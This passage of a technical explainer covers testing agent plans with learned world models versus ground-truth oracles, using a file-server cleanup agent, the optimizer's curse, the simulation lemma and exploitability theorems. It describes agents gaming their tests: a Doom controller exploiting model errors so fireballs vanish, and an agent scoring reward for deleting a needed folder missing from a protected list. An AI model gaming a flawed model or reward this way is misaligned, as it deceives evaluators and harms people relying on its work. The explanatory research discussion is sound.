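# Evaluating planning and safety with learned world models and with ground-truth environment oracles

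## What a learned world model is and what a ground-truth oracle is

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that chooses actions one after another to reach a goal, such as a chess program, the controller of a robot arm, or a language model that types commands into a computer. The system it acts on is its environment. To test whether an agent's plans work and whether they do damage, developers can let it act in the environment itself, in a faithful copy, or in a learned world model. A learned world model is a model, now usually a neural network, that has learned from recorded data to predict what the environment would do after a given action. Testing in a learned world model is often cheaper, and nothing breaks when a plan goes wrong. But the model makes errors, so a plan that succeeds in it may fail in the environment itself.

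A ground-truth oracle is whatever the testers accept as the final authority on what happens, or on whether the outcome counts as success or harm. It can be the environment, a game engine, a written rule, a panel of experts, or even another model.

The idea of an internal model that an agent consults before it acts is old. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li et al., 2026) traces it through the cognitive science of the 1960s and the control theory of the 1970s. Much of the current use of the term "world model" goes back to *World Models* by Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), who trained a game-playing agent entirely inside a network's predictions and then moved it to the actual game. The term has since spread and is now used in different senses. In computer vision, for example, it often means a generator of video or 3D scenes. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) points out that results under one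 meaning of the term may not be comparable with results under another.

Only a fairly narrow definition of a world model is useful for testing plans. Hou and colleagues write the model as a probability, p(x<sub>t+1:t+H</sub> | x<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t:t+H−1</sub>, l), which gives the likelihood of each sequence of the next H states, given the present state, the actions over those H steps and an instruction l. The actions matter most, because a generator that produces the same video whatever the action cannot be used to distinguish a good plan from a bad one, even if the video looks perfect.

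### An agent that tidies a file server

Suppose an agent on a nearly full company file server is told to free at least 40 gigabytes (GB) without removing anything that somebody still needs. Three folders look like candidates for deletion. The `tmp` folder holds 30 GB of leftovers, including an 8 GB scratch file that a stalled program still has open. The `logs` folder holds 25 GB of old logs that nobody will read again. The `backup-old` folder holds 40 GB that nobody has changed for two years, but the payroll program reads from it once a month through a symbolic link, a small file elsewhere on the disk that points to the folder.

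The state, s, is everything about the server that affects what happens next, including files, permissions, links, and running programs. An action, a, is one command. The agent never sees the whole state, only an observation, which is the text the command prints. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick the next command from what it has seen so far. Running the policy from a starting state produces a rollout, which is a sequence of commands and observations. The horizon is the number of steps a plan or prediction covers. A test is closed-loop if each command depends on the observation from the one before.

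Scoring a rollout requires a reward for each step. Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard formal framework, the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a transition function, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The return of a rollout is the discounted sum J = r<sub>0</sub> + γr<sub>1</sub> + γ²r<sub>2</sub> + … Suppose the file-server agent earns one point per gigabyte freed and loses 1,000 points for removing something still in use, with γ = 1. Deleting `tmp` and `logs` then returns 47 points rather than 55, because Linux frees a deleted file's space only when the last program using it closes it, and the 8 GB scratch file is still open. Deleting all three folders returns −913.

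A planner estimates such numbers in advance by predicting where each of several candidate command sequences leads, then picks the sequence with the highest predicted return. If its predictions miss both the open file and the symbolic link, the three-folder plan comes out at 95 points and the safe plan at 55, so the planner picks the one that breaks payroll. Picking the highest predicted return tends to favor plans whose returns the planner overestimates, a problem researchers call model exploitation.

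The same agent can be tested in two different ways. One is to actually run its commands in a sandbox, an isolated computer holding a copy of the server's files. *Endless Terminals* (2026) describes such a sandbox, in which a container keeps one shell session (the program that reads and runs typed commands) open throughout, runs each command in it, and returns the output, any error messages and whether the command succeeded. If the agent deletes a folder in step two, the folder is gone in step three because the disk has changed.

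A learned world model predicts the result of a command without executing it. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, presents a language model that predicts the reply to a command from a description of the system, the exchange so far and the command itself. The team trained it on more than ten million recorded interactions in seven kinds of environment, including terminals. The description can list the installed packages, the free disk space and the working directory, but the model has to infer the rest of the server's state from the conversation. On a file server, this includes any changes made by earlier commands, since they can affect the result of the next one. *MLE-World* (2026) predicts what a machine-learning experiment would print, and its model can ignore earlier exchanges because each candidate program is self-contained.

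Predicting the text a command prints is also easier than predicting its effect on the server. The Linux command that deletes a folder prints nothing when it succeeds, so a learned model that predicts an empty reply is right about the observation whatever the folder held. If the model is wrong about the folder's contents, the error surfaces only when a later command or a person needs those files. Ragsdale and Boppana (2026), in *Template Gap Reconstruction for Shell Output Simulation with Small Language Models*, note that shell replies depend on the contents of the file system, permissions, the values of variables and the programs available. One of their examples is a command that prints a file's size, with the recorded reply `size=128`. The word "size" can be predicted from the command, but the number depends on the file on that disk. A prediction of `size=928` would match the record in all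 but one character and still give the agent the wrong file size.

Their measurements fit this picture and suggest that fixed phrases are the easy part of imitating a computer. They gave small language models the recurring wording of a reply and had them fill in only the gaps. With the best-fitting wording supplied and at most 64 characters missing, similarity to the recorded output averaged 0.964 (1 is identical), compared with 0.812 when the models wrote the whole reply. Where the missing text was longest, supplying the wording did not help (0.772 compared with 0.790).

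### True dynamics, the learned estimate and what can be uncertain

The true dynamics, T(s′ | s, a), give the probability that the environment moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. For a game, the rules specify T. For a file server, T follows from the operating system and the hardware, and nobody has written it out in full. A learned world model, T̂(s′ | s, a), is an estimate of T.

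The simplest way to estimate a transition probability is to count outcomes. Moerland and colleagues give the estimate as T̂(s′ | s, a) = n(s, a, s′) / Σ n(s, a, ·), the number of times action a led from s to s′ divided by the number of times a was tried in s. Suppose the agent can also move files to an archive machine over an unreliable network, and that of 20 recorded attempts, 18 finished and 2 timed out. The estimated probability of success is 0.9. A table of such counts would be too large for a system as big as a file server, so practical models are neural networks that generalise from similar cases, but this small example shows the two kinds of uncertainty.

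Some of the uncertainty about the next transfer is aleatoric, because the network drops connections at random. Another thousand records would make the 0.9 estimate more precise, but the outcome of the next transfer would still be uncertain. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data and shrinks as data arrive. If a command appears in the records once and worked, the count formula gives it a probability of 1/1, or 1, the same as a command that worked a thousand times out of a thousand. The first command has more epistemic uncertainty, but the formula doesn't show it, so a tester who wants to know it has to estimate it another way.

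A common way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty is to train several networks and compare their predictions. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) trains each network on a resampled copy of the data to output both a mean and a variance. Large variances from the individual networks suggest randomness in the environment (aleatoric uncertainty), while disagreement between networks suggests missing data (epistemic uncertainty). *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018) calculates both for simulated rollouts. The aleatoric part is the average of the variances within each network's predictions, and the epistemic part is the variance of the networks' averages. If five networks predict that compressing `logs` will save 17, 18, 18, 18 and 19 GB, the epistemic uncertainty is low. If they predict 2, 5, 14, 22 and 30 GB for a rare file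 format, it is high. Networks can also agree and be wrong. If their training records contain no symbolic links, all five could wrongly predict that deleting `backup-old` is harmless.

Moerland and colleagues point out that a network trained to predict a single next state by minimising squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes. If a deletion frees 8 GB half the time and nothing the other half, the network predicts 4 GB, which never happens.

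They also distinguish partial observability from both kinds of uncertainty. A listing of `tmp` doesn't show which files are open, so the agent can't tell from it that the scratch file is open. This isn't a matter of chance, nor is it necessarily a gap in the training data. The agent could find out by running one more command, but a planner that treats the doubt as chance will not run it.

### Three places where a test needs an answer

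A planner needs a prediction of what each candidate plan would do, an environment has to carry out the chosen commands and return responses, and a person or program has to judge whether the result was a success, a failure or a harm. The predictions, responses and judgments can each come from the ground truth or from a learned substitute, independently of one another. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) makes part of this distinction by separating the simulator, which carries states forward under actions, from the planner, which queries the simulator and chooses actions.

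The same learned model can be used in more than one of these places. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an October survey of 163 works, distinguishes planning with a model, learning from imagined experience, and using the model to evaluate a policy built elsewhere. Ha and Schmidhuber's work is an example of the second. Their agent learned to dodge fireballs inside a network that imitated the shooter game Doom. It was then tested in the game itself, where a rollout could last up to 2,100 time steps and the task counted as solved if the agent survived more than 750 on average over 100 rollouts. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaWorld-1*, used learned video models for evaluation, running robot policies both inside the models and on physical robots. The policy sees the opening frame of a real episode and outputs an action, the video model generates what the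 cameras would show next, and the policy acts on that. People or a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) then grade the generated episode against the real one.

| Set-up | Model the planner consults | Where the actions take effect | Judge | What a good result establishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go | True: the rules | True: the same rules | True: the rules fix who won | Strength at the game itself |
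| File-server agent with a learned planning model, run in the sandbox | Learned | True, for that sandbox | A script that checks the disk; true as far as its checks go | The plans work on that copy of the server, in spite of the model's errors |
| Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom agent | Learned: the agent compares no plans, but each action it picks, in training and in the game, depends on the network's internal state, which carries a forecast of the next frame | True: the game | True: the game counts the steps survived | What the agent learned in the model carries over to the game |
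| Ma and colleagues' robot policies in a video model | None: the policy reacts directly | Learned | People or a vision-language model | A forecast of real results, as good as its match with paired real trials |
| File-server agent run wholly in predicted text | Learned | Learned | Learned: a language model | The plan is worth trying in the sandbox |

The setup in the bottom row is the weak one, though it is also the cheapest to run. Its three learned parts can be consistent with one another without matching any real server. If the planning model fails to account for the symbolic link, the model that simulates the server may also fail to, and a judge that reads only the transcript would then miss the error because the transcript shows a tidy disk and a polite agent.

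The first two columns also differ in practice. Planning usually involves trying several actions from the same state, which a live environment doesn't allow. Once the agent has deleted a folder, the next command starts from a server without it. *A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2020) calls this irreversible access, and uses the word "model" only for something that can be queried in any order. By that definition, a sandbox with snapshots is a model. Testers can restore it after each attempt and let the planner search in it directly, so that the same program supplies both the forecasts and the actual consequences. They can then replace the learned model with the sandbox and measure how much the learned model's errors affected the planner's results, a procedure called oracle ablation.

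### "Oracle" names a role

The word "oracle" describes the role a source of answers plays in a test, not an intrinsic property of the source. A transition oracle provides what happens next if the agent takes a given action. An evaluation oracle determines whether a plan, an outcome or an action was correct or safe. The sandbox is a transition oracle for the file-server agent, but it is not an evaluation oracle, because someone still has to decide whether a disk with `backup-old` missing is a bad state.

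This use of "oracle" comes from software testing. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) explains it with a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. A tester runs the function on 1900 and gets "false". To judge that output correct, the tester must know that 1900 was not a leap year. The oracle is whatever supplies that knowledge. For most real programs, nobody has the right answers readily available, and testers call this the oracle problem.

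Mughal and Bilal advise asking what one would point to if somebody challenged the verdict. They find seven possibilities in the literature: the current code, a written specification, a separate implementation, an earlier version, criteria that a person supplies, plain signs of trouble such as a crash, and the knowledge stored in a language model. They don't list using a language model as a judge, because that describes how a verdict is computed and not what it is based on. If a model applies the company's written retention policy to the agent's deletions, its verdict is based on the policy; without the policy, the verdict is based on whatever the model learned in training about what companies tend to keep. Just over half of the 83 studies they reviewed use no specification to reach verdicts. They rank the sources by trustworthiness by arguing about what a verdict can appeal to. They did not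 measure error rates, and a sloppy specification may well do worse than a good model.

The term "ground truth" overstates how reliable any of these oracles can be. *A Methodological Analysis of Empirical Studies in Quantum Software Testing* (2026) uses it for an ideal oracle that never passes a faulty result or fails a good one, which practical oracles only approximate. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) goes further and calls the assumption of a single ground-truth oracle unreasonable, because engineers may disagree about what behaviour is correct. On the file server, for example, the administrator and the head of accounts may disagree about whether the agent should have deleted the logs from 2019.

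### The candidates and their blind spots

The real environment, fitted with instruments, is the strongest candidate for a ground-truth oracle because it does not approximate its own dynamics. However, it is slow and measures only what somebody installed a sensor for. Ma and colleagues cite an earlier robotics project, OpenVLA, that needed 100 human hours for 2,500 rollouts, or about two and a half minutes each. They add that nobody can return a physical robot to exactly the same starting position. Dangerous events are also rare in reality, and nobody wants to provoke them. Wang and colleagues say that instruments also miss intent and delayed damage. For example, the payroll program reads its folder once a month, so an hour-long test on the live server finds nothing wrong.

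A physics simulator computes motion and contact from equations. It takes little compute to rerun and can start two different plans from an identical state. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) notes that it can also verify at every step that physical invariants hold, whereas a learned world model generally offers evidence that a scene is plausible. Whether a simulator's output counts as ground truth depends on what it simulates. The Doom engine is itself the environment, so a fireball hit it registers is correct by definition. But a physics engine that registers a gripper holding a cloth is estimating what real cloth would do, and Ma and colleagues count soft objects and heavy contact among the cases where such estimates tend to fail. Engineers also have to build each scene by hand, and whatever they leave out of the simulator may also be missing from the agent's training.

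Like a game engine, an executable sandbox is exact within its limits because it actually runs commands, but it can't reproduce what its builders left out. *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026) describes a sandbox that cuts off the network, confines writing to one directory and refuses commands that match patterns of recursive deletion (deleting a folder and everything in it). These precautions are sensible for running an untrusted agent, but they would invalidate the file-server test. The filter blocks the most harmful thing the agent can do, so the test would record a refused command where the live server would lose a folder. Similarly, in a copy that contains the files but not the payroll program, the folder would disappear without causing an error.

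Formal specifications express the verdict as conditions that a program can check, for example that free space has risen by 40 GB and that every path on a protected list still exists. Anyone can inspect and rerun such a rule, but it covers only what its writers thought of. If `backup-old` isn't on the list, its deletion counts as a success. Often there is no specification at all, which *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* (2026) gives as the main limit of this kind of oracle. The paper adds that the usual substitutes also fall short, because comparing a program with its own earlier behaviour preserves any fault it already had, and watching for crashes misses errors that don't cause one. Deleting the wrong folder, for example, may not cause a crash.

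Human experts can weigh context that no rule captures. The administrator, for example, may remember why the link exists. But experts cost money and disagree with one another. For *GigaWorld-1*, three annotators scored each generated episode from 0 to 3, with two of the points depending on whether the model reached the same outcome as the real robot, and a fourth, senior annotator made spot checks. When preparing their data, the researchers also discarded rollouts whose outcome stayed ambiguous after people had checked it. This is a reasonable way to get clean labels, but it means the benchmark doesn't cover cases in which success is hard to define. Testers would probably want an expert more often in those cases than in others.

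A language-model judge can assess more transcripts or videos than any human panel. But it adds a second learned model to the test, with its own error rate and calibration (whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right), and its training data may include the test cases. If the judge and the simulated environment come from the same family of models, they may make the same mistake about what a command does. Experiments are needed to determine whether a program or a language model makes the better simulator or judge for a given task.

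Since every candidate oracle has some flaw, Wang and colleagues want benchmark reports to name the evaluation oracle, measure agreement between oracles when several are available, and state which aspects of reality the oracle leaves out. They would also like to see how a benchmark's conclusions change under a different oracle. This is easy to check in the file-server test, where the script and the administrator can judge the same hundred runs and an evaluator can look at the ones where they differ.

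### Four layers of evidence

An oracle determines whether a result is right, but not how much the result shows. Wang and colleagues sort evidence into four layers to judge that.

Model-level evidence concerns whether the learned model predicts the next reply correctly and whether its stated confidence matches its accuracy. Planning-level evidence concerns how the predictions affect the choice of plan. A model that overestimates every file size by 2 per cent still ranks the plans in the same order, whereas a model that is wrong only about one symbolic link ranks the worst plan first. Behaviour-level evidence comes from executed actions and covers what was on the disk before and after them, and whether the agent noticed a mistake and restored the folder. Operational evidence covers a system in use over time, including how fast a monitor raises the alarm, how long recovery takes, and whether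 a repaired fault returns after an update.

Good performance in one layer does not guarantee good performance in the next. Wang and colleagues give the example of a driving model whose forecasts of pedestrians' positions are well calibrated over three seconds on held-out city routes. That calibration does not establish whether the planner keeps its distance from pedestrians or what the car's collision rate is. Good behaviour does not prove that the model is good, either. A file-server agent may do no harm in a hundred sandbox runs because a filter stopped it each time, even though its planning model is wrong about everything that matters.

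### What a test report should contain

For stating results, Wang and colleagues propose a fixed sentence that names the operating assumptions and the version of the system, what the method changes, the metric and test distribution, and the deepest layer at which anyone observed an effect. If a field is empty, the claim counts as incomplete. Much of that comes down to five lines. For an imaginary run of the file-server test they might read:

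- **Claim:** in 96 of 100 runs the agent, planning with version 3 of the learned model, freed at least 40 GB and removed nothing on the protected list (behaviour level).
- **Source of transitions:** a sandbox, restored before each run from a snapshot of the server, executed the commands; the learned model supplied only the planner's forecasts.
- **Source of verdicts:** a script compared the disk before and after each run with a list of protected paths that two administrators had written.
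- **Horizon:** at most 30 commands per run, with the check directly after the last one.
- **What the oracle does not represent:** the payroll program and other monthly jobs, people working on the server during the run, network drives, and any file that is needed but missing from the list.

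## Why plans score higher inside the learned model than in the environment

A planner that picks the plan with the highest predicted return tends to pick one whose return the model overestimates, even if the model is right on average. Suppose the planner compares 100 plans, each with a true return of 10 points, and the model's prediction errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 points. The largest of 100 such errors averages about 2.5 standard deviations, or 5 points. The chosen plan therefore has a predicted return of about 15 points, but the agent gets 10 when it carries the plan out.

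The gap widens as the planner compares more plans. The winning plan's predicted return averages about 13.1 with 10 plans and about 16.5 with 1,000, although the model is equally accurate in both cases. The winner still earns the same 10 points in the environment.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of several alternatives and recommend the one with the highest estimate. The corrected figures in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) show that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values of the alternatives get further apart. This makes sense because a plan that is much better than the rest can be chosen without being overestimated.

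When all 100 plans are equally good, choosing an overestimated one loses nothing, because any other choice would also have earned 10. But when the model predicts some plans more accurately than others, searching for the highest prediction favors the less accurately predicted plans and can lead to a worse choice. If one of the 100 plans is replaced with a familiar one that earns 12 and that the model predicts exactly, the planner picks it only when all 99 other predictions fall below 12, which happens about once in 27 million searches. Otherwise, it picks a plan that is predicted to earn about 15 but earns only 10.

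A natural remedy is to score the winning plan with a second model. If the second model's errors average zero and are independent of the first model's, its prediction for the winner averages 10 and the exaggeration disappears. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show how much the remedy depends on these two conditions. They found 55 papers from the past decade of *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven decisions, and 53 of them estimated the gains with a predictive model. The usual defences were that the model was accurate and well calibrated, that the historical data came from random assignment, that the type of model was flexible enough to fit the truth, or that the policy was learned from one half of the data and evaluated on the other.

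A simulation tested these defences on a program that assigns refugees to cities so that more of them find work. The artificial data closely resembled a real case, except that no assignment could do better than a random one. A published evaluation method still estimated a gain of around 60 per cent. Published estimates for the real problem run from 22 to 75 per cent, but the original method would have produced gains of that size whether or not they existed. They may well exist, and one of the criticised teams has since estimated them without a model of the outcomes.

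Splitting the data fails because models trained on separate halves can make the same mistake, for example if neither half of the file server's records contains a symbolic link. Bastani and colleagues trace these shared errors to models that are too simple to represent the true relationship, and to regularisation, which pulls estimates toward zero where data are scarce. Such a model can be accurate on held-out records and still be wrong about the decisions a new policy would make, because the records contain few of those decisions.

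### How one-step errors accumulate

Assigning a refugee to a city is a single decision. In a plan with many steps, errors can also grow because the model takes its own predictions as input. It predicts the state after the first command, then uses that predicted state to predict the effect of the second command, and so on.

Suppose a model of the file server adds at most 0.1 GB of error to its prediction of free disk space at each command and carries earlier errors forward unchanged. After 30 commands, the predicted free space can be off by 3 GB. If the agent earns one point per free gigabyte after each command, the errors add up across all the steps (0.1 + 0.2 + … + 3.0), and the predicted return can be off by 46.5 points. For 10 commands, it can be off by only 5.5 points, so tripling the number of commands makes the maximum error more than eight times as large. *Understanding Rollout Error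 in Graph World Models* (2026) derives the general result that when a model carries errors forward unchanged, the upper bound on the return error grows with the square of the horizon.

Errors can grow, shrink or stay the same from one step to the next, depending on the environment and the model. If each command adds 0.1 GB of error and each step increases the existing error by 20 per cent, the total can reach 118 GB after 30 commands. If each step instead reduces the existing error by 20 per cent, the total never exceeds 0.5 GB. Errors grow in predictions of a double pendulum, whose motion is chaotic, and shrink in predictions of a ball settling at the bottom of a bowl. One-step accuracy that is sufficient for one task can therefore be far too low for another.

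Prediction errors can also lead to states that the environment never produces. Talvitie (2018), in *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, gives the example of a simple shooting game in which firing a bullet loses 1 point, a bullseye earns 20 and any other hit earns 10. The model predicts each pixel from a small patch of the screen around it. As a bullet approaches a target, the patches around some of the target's pixels don't include the bullet, so the model predicts a garbled image of the hit that the game could never show. The rules assign points only to images that can occur, so even a reward function that is perfect on every real state may assign any value to this one. In Talvitie's experiments, planning with such a function could fail badly.

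Talvitie's remedy is to run the model and the environment side by side on the same actions, and to train the reward function to assign the model's inaccurate state the reward that the environment gave at that step. Errors in the predicted state then do no harm to planning as long as the predicted reward is correct.

### The simulation lemma

A standard result, the simulation lemma, limits how far the predicted return of a policy can be from its true return. In words, if the model's one-step predictions are never off by more than a fixed amount, then its estimate of any policy's return is off by at most an amount that grows roughly with the square of the horizon. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the original version, for rewards between 0 and 1 per step, as

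|V − V̂| ≤ ε<sub>R</sub> / (1 − γ) + γε<sub>T</sub> / (2(1 − γ)²)

Here V is the policy's true expected return from some state, V̂ is the return the model predicts, and γ is the discount factor. The largest error in the predicted reward is ε<sub>R</sub>, and the largest error in the transition probabilities is ε<sub>T</sub>, measured by summing the absolute differences over all possible next states.

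The bound is easier to interpret in terms of the total variation distance, d = ε<sub>T</sub>/2, and the effective horizon, h = 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps that matter. If a transfer to the archive machine succeeds with probability 0.90 and the model predicts 0.91, then d for that action is 0.01. The lemma uses the largest d over all states and actions. With rewards of at most 1 per step, h is also the highest possible return. If the model has the rewards right, the bound becomes d × h(h − 1).

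That bound is too loose for long horizons. The usual proof adds another 1 per cent of misplaced probability at every step, so the total eventually exceeds 100 per cent. Lobel and Parr instead track the share of probability on which the model and the environment still agree. With d = 0.01, at least 99 per cent of that share remains after each step, so at least about 37 per cent is left after 100 steps. Their bound, again assuming the model's rewards are correct, is h − h/(1 + (h − 1)d), and no smaller bound holds in general.

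| Effective horizon h, also the highest possible return | Original bound for d = 0.01 | Lobel and Parr's bound for d = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 24.5 | 16.4 |
| 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 200 | 398 (more than any return can be) | 133 |

Lobel and Parr construct two environments, each with only two states, to show that errors of this size can occur. In the first, an agent in the rewarding state stays there forever. In the second, it has a small chance at each step of moving to a state that it can't leave and that gives no reward. Suppose the model describes the first environment but the real one is the second, with a 1 per cent chance of moving. At an effective horizon of 100, the model predicts a return of 100, but the agent gets about 50. Omitting a rare, permanent failure from the model causes about the largest overestimate that a one-step error of that size can produce.

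The lemma compares one policy in two environments, whereas a planner uses the model to choose between policies. Lobel and Parr cover this case too. The model may underestimate the policy that is best in the environment, by at most the bound. The planner picks a policy that scores at least as well in the model, and the model may overestimate this one, again by at most the bound. The chosen policy's return in the environment is therefore at most twice the bound below the best policy's. For d = 0.01, this maximum loss is under 2 points at a horizon of 10 and almost all the available points at a horizon of 100.

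### A controller that cheated its model of Doom

Ha and Schmidhuber ran into the problem in 2018 while training an agent to play the shooter game Doom. They recorded 10,000 rollouts of random play and trained a network to predict the next compressed frame and whether the agent would die. They then used an evolutionary algorithm to adjust the 1,088 parameters of a small controller so that it survived as long as possible inside the network's predictions.

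In early runs the controller found ways of moving that kept the monsters in the model from ever shooting, and others that made fireballs vanish as they started to form. Neither trick works in the game. The network had learned only from random play, so unusual sequences of moves could lead to situations where its predictions were wrong. The controller also received the network's hidden state, the internal memory it uses to generate the next frame. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

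They made cheating harder by adding randomness. For each next frame the network outputs a mixture of several bell curves, which can stand for distinct events, such as a monster shooting or holding its fire. A setting called the temperature controls how widely the model samples from the mixture. At a temperature of 0.1 it almost always produced the likeliest continuation, and the monsters never fired, whatever the controller did. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and then ran each in the game for 100 rollouts. The scores are average survival times in steps, with standard deviations:

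| Temperature during training | Score in the model | Score in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play, for comparison | – | 210 ± 108 |

The two controllers with nearly perfect scores in the model did no better in the game than random play. At higher temperatures the model's responses vary more, so controllers trained there could not rely on tricks that need one particular response and had to learn to dodge. At a temperature of 1.15, the controller scored higher in the game than in the model, because the model had become harder than the game. At 1.30 the model was so random that the controller learned less, though its results in the game varied less.

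If Ha and Schmidhuber had chosen the temperature by scores inside the learned model, they would have picked 0.10, the setting with the lowest score in the game. They could tell that 1.15 was best only because they could also test in the game.

### Models that rank policies in opposite orders

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) turns the idea of model exploitation into a definition. Let J(π) be the expected return of policy π in the environment and Ĵ(π) its expected return in the learned model. The environment and the model form an exploitable pair if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

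J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

The file server's two plans are such a pair. The safe plan scores higher in the sandbox (47 points to −913), but the three-folder plan scores higher in the flawed model (95 to 55). The definition depends only on the order of the plans, so a model that halves every return is not exploitable, but a model may be exploitable even if its returns are accurate to within a point.

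The paper's main theorem applies to any set that contains some policy together with every slight variation of that policy's action probabilities. On such a set, a model and an environment are exploitable unless one of them gives every policy the same return or the two rank all policies identically.

The environment and the learned model each assign a return to every policy. If the direction in which return rises fastest differs between them at some policy, then some small change to that policy raises the return in one and lowers it in the other. Making that change and making the opposite change give two policies that the environment and the model rank in opposite orders. If the direction is the same at every policy, the two rankings agree everywhere. The paper shows that these are the only two possibilities. Restricting the planner to nearly optimal policies, or to policies that hardly ever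 act at random, doesn't help, because those sets still leave room for these small changes.

The paper's title is a little stronger than its theorem, which allows an exception for an imperfect model that ranks policies perfectly. The paper constructs such a model by blending the true transition probabilities with 30 per cent pure chance. The model is clearly inaccurate, with d = 0.14, yet it correctly ranks all the policies in the example's one-parameter family. The theorem also doesn't establish how large the inversions are. Two nearly identical policies may differ by only a millionth of a point, which is too little for the planner's choice between them to matter. The theorem doesn't apply to a planner that compares a fixed list of 100 command sequences, because a finite list doesn't include every slight variation of a sequence. There is no known general condition for determining whether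 a model is safe on such a list.

The definition of model exploitation follows Skalse and colleagues' earlier definition of reward hacking, in which two reward functions rank a pair of policies in opposite orders. In model exploitation, the reward is right but the learned model's prediction is wrong. An agent that earns full marks in the sandbox for deleting a folder missing from the protected list is reward hacking, because the sandbox correctly shows what happens but the reward is wrong.

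Any case of model exploitation can be rewritten as reward hacking with a suitably chosen second reward function, but reward hacking cannot always be rewritten as exploitation. For instance, when reward depends only on the action, two reward functions can rank the actions differently, while every model of the environment gives the same ranking. Skalse and colleagues showed that, for finite lists of policies and under mild conditions, some different but unhackable reward function exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that the matching guarantee for transition models fails. Its counterexample is a task in which all models rank the three available policies identically, so no model could mislead the planner.

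### The safe horizon

Since tiny inversions hardly matter, the paper also defines a tolerance, e. A pair is e-exploitable only if the environment prefers one policy by more than e and the model prefers the other by more than e. For rewards between 0 and 1 per step, it then derives the longest effective horizon at which such inversions are impossible:

H = [(1 + e) + √((1 − e)² + 4e/d)] / 2

Suppose the model predicts a higher return for one policy than for another by more than e, but in the environment the order is reversed, also by more than e. Then the model's errors on the two policies' returns must total more than 2e. Lobel and Parr's bound limits the error for each policy, so the bound must be larger than e. A bound of e or less therefore rules out such an inversion, and H is the horizon at which the bound equals e.

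With d = 0.01 and e = 1, the square root is √400 = 20 and H = (2 + 20)/2 = 11. A model whose one-step probabilities are never off by more than 1 per cent is safe, in this sense, for about 11 steps. At a horizon of 100 with the same d, inversions of up to about 50 points out of a possible 100 cannot be ruled out. To bring the tolerance back to 1 point at that horizon, which is about nine times as long, d would have to fall to about 0.0001, making the model roughly a hundred times as accurate. The paper also gives √(e/d) as a quick, conservative approximation, which yields 10 steps here.

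H limits only the smaller of the two differences, so it can understate the harm in a safety test. On the file server, the three-folder plan scores 40 points higher than the safe plan in the model, but the safe plan scores 960 points higher in the sandbox. This is an inversion of 40 under the definition, although the harm is 960. The simulation lemma's limit on planning loss, which is twice the bound, is a better guide to how bad the outcome can be.

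If a single command on the file server can earn anything from −960 to 40 points, a tolerance of 1 on the paper's scale is 1,000 points on the server's, enough to let the agent break payroll. A model that assigns probability 1 to `backup-old` having no link pointing to it has d = 1 for that deletion, however accurate it is elsewhere, so the safe horizon for e = 1 is 2 steps.

### How large the gap is in practice

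These bounds describe the worst case, and most models do better. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* compares its bound with the actual inversions in two small examples where the highest possible return is 10. The bounds were 8.79 and 8.52, and the largest actual inversions were 0.66 and 4.35. The model with the larger one-step error (d = 0.81 compared with 0.64) had the smaller inversion, so d alone is a poor predictor of how far a planner will go wrong. In a large environment, d is also practically impossible to measure because it depends on the single worst state and action. The proofs assume finitely many states and an agent that sees the full state. A robot arm violates the first assumption because its position varies continuously, and the file-server agent violates the second.

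*Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. Its planner takes a few action sequences proposed by a trained policy and improves each one by following the gradient of the predicted return. It then carries out only the first action of the best sequence and plans again from the new observation, an approach called model predictive control. Because each plan starts from a real observation, prediction errors cannot accumulate beyond the planning horizon, which was 15 steps in the version tested for exploitation. On Acrobot Swingup, a simulated task in which a two-part pendulum must swing itself upright, the paper describes the differences between predicted and actual returns as "quite small".

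Spieler and Behnke credit the short horizon and the replanning, which fits the theory. A weaker selection effect probably helps too, since their planner compares 5 candidates at each step, while some others compare 1,000. But the evidence is thin, because it comes from one task, with three training runs and ten test episodes each. This version of the agent also averaged only 147 on a scale that goes up to 1,000, and correctly predicting poor results is a weak test of whether the planner exploits the model's errors.

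A short horizon also shifts part of the problem to the value estimate, which such planners usually add to account for all the reward still to come after the last planned step. This estimate is learned and can also be wrong. On a harder task, in which a simulated dog has to run, Spieler and Behnke found that the value estimates of an earlier planner, TD-MPC2, were too high early in training and too low at the end. Lengthening the horizon does not reliably help, and in some of their tests it lowered the score.

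Replanning is also limited on the file server. A robot that reaches a little too far can correct itself at the next step, but an agent that deletes the wrong folder finds out only after the deletion, which replanning may not be able to undo.

### Pessimism under uncertainty

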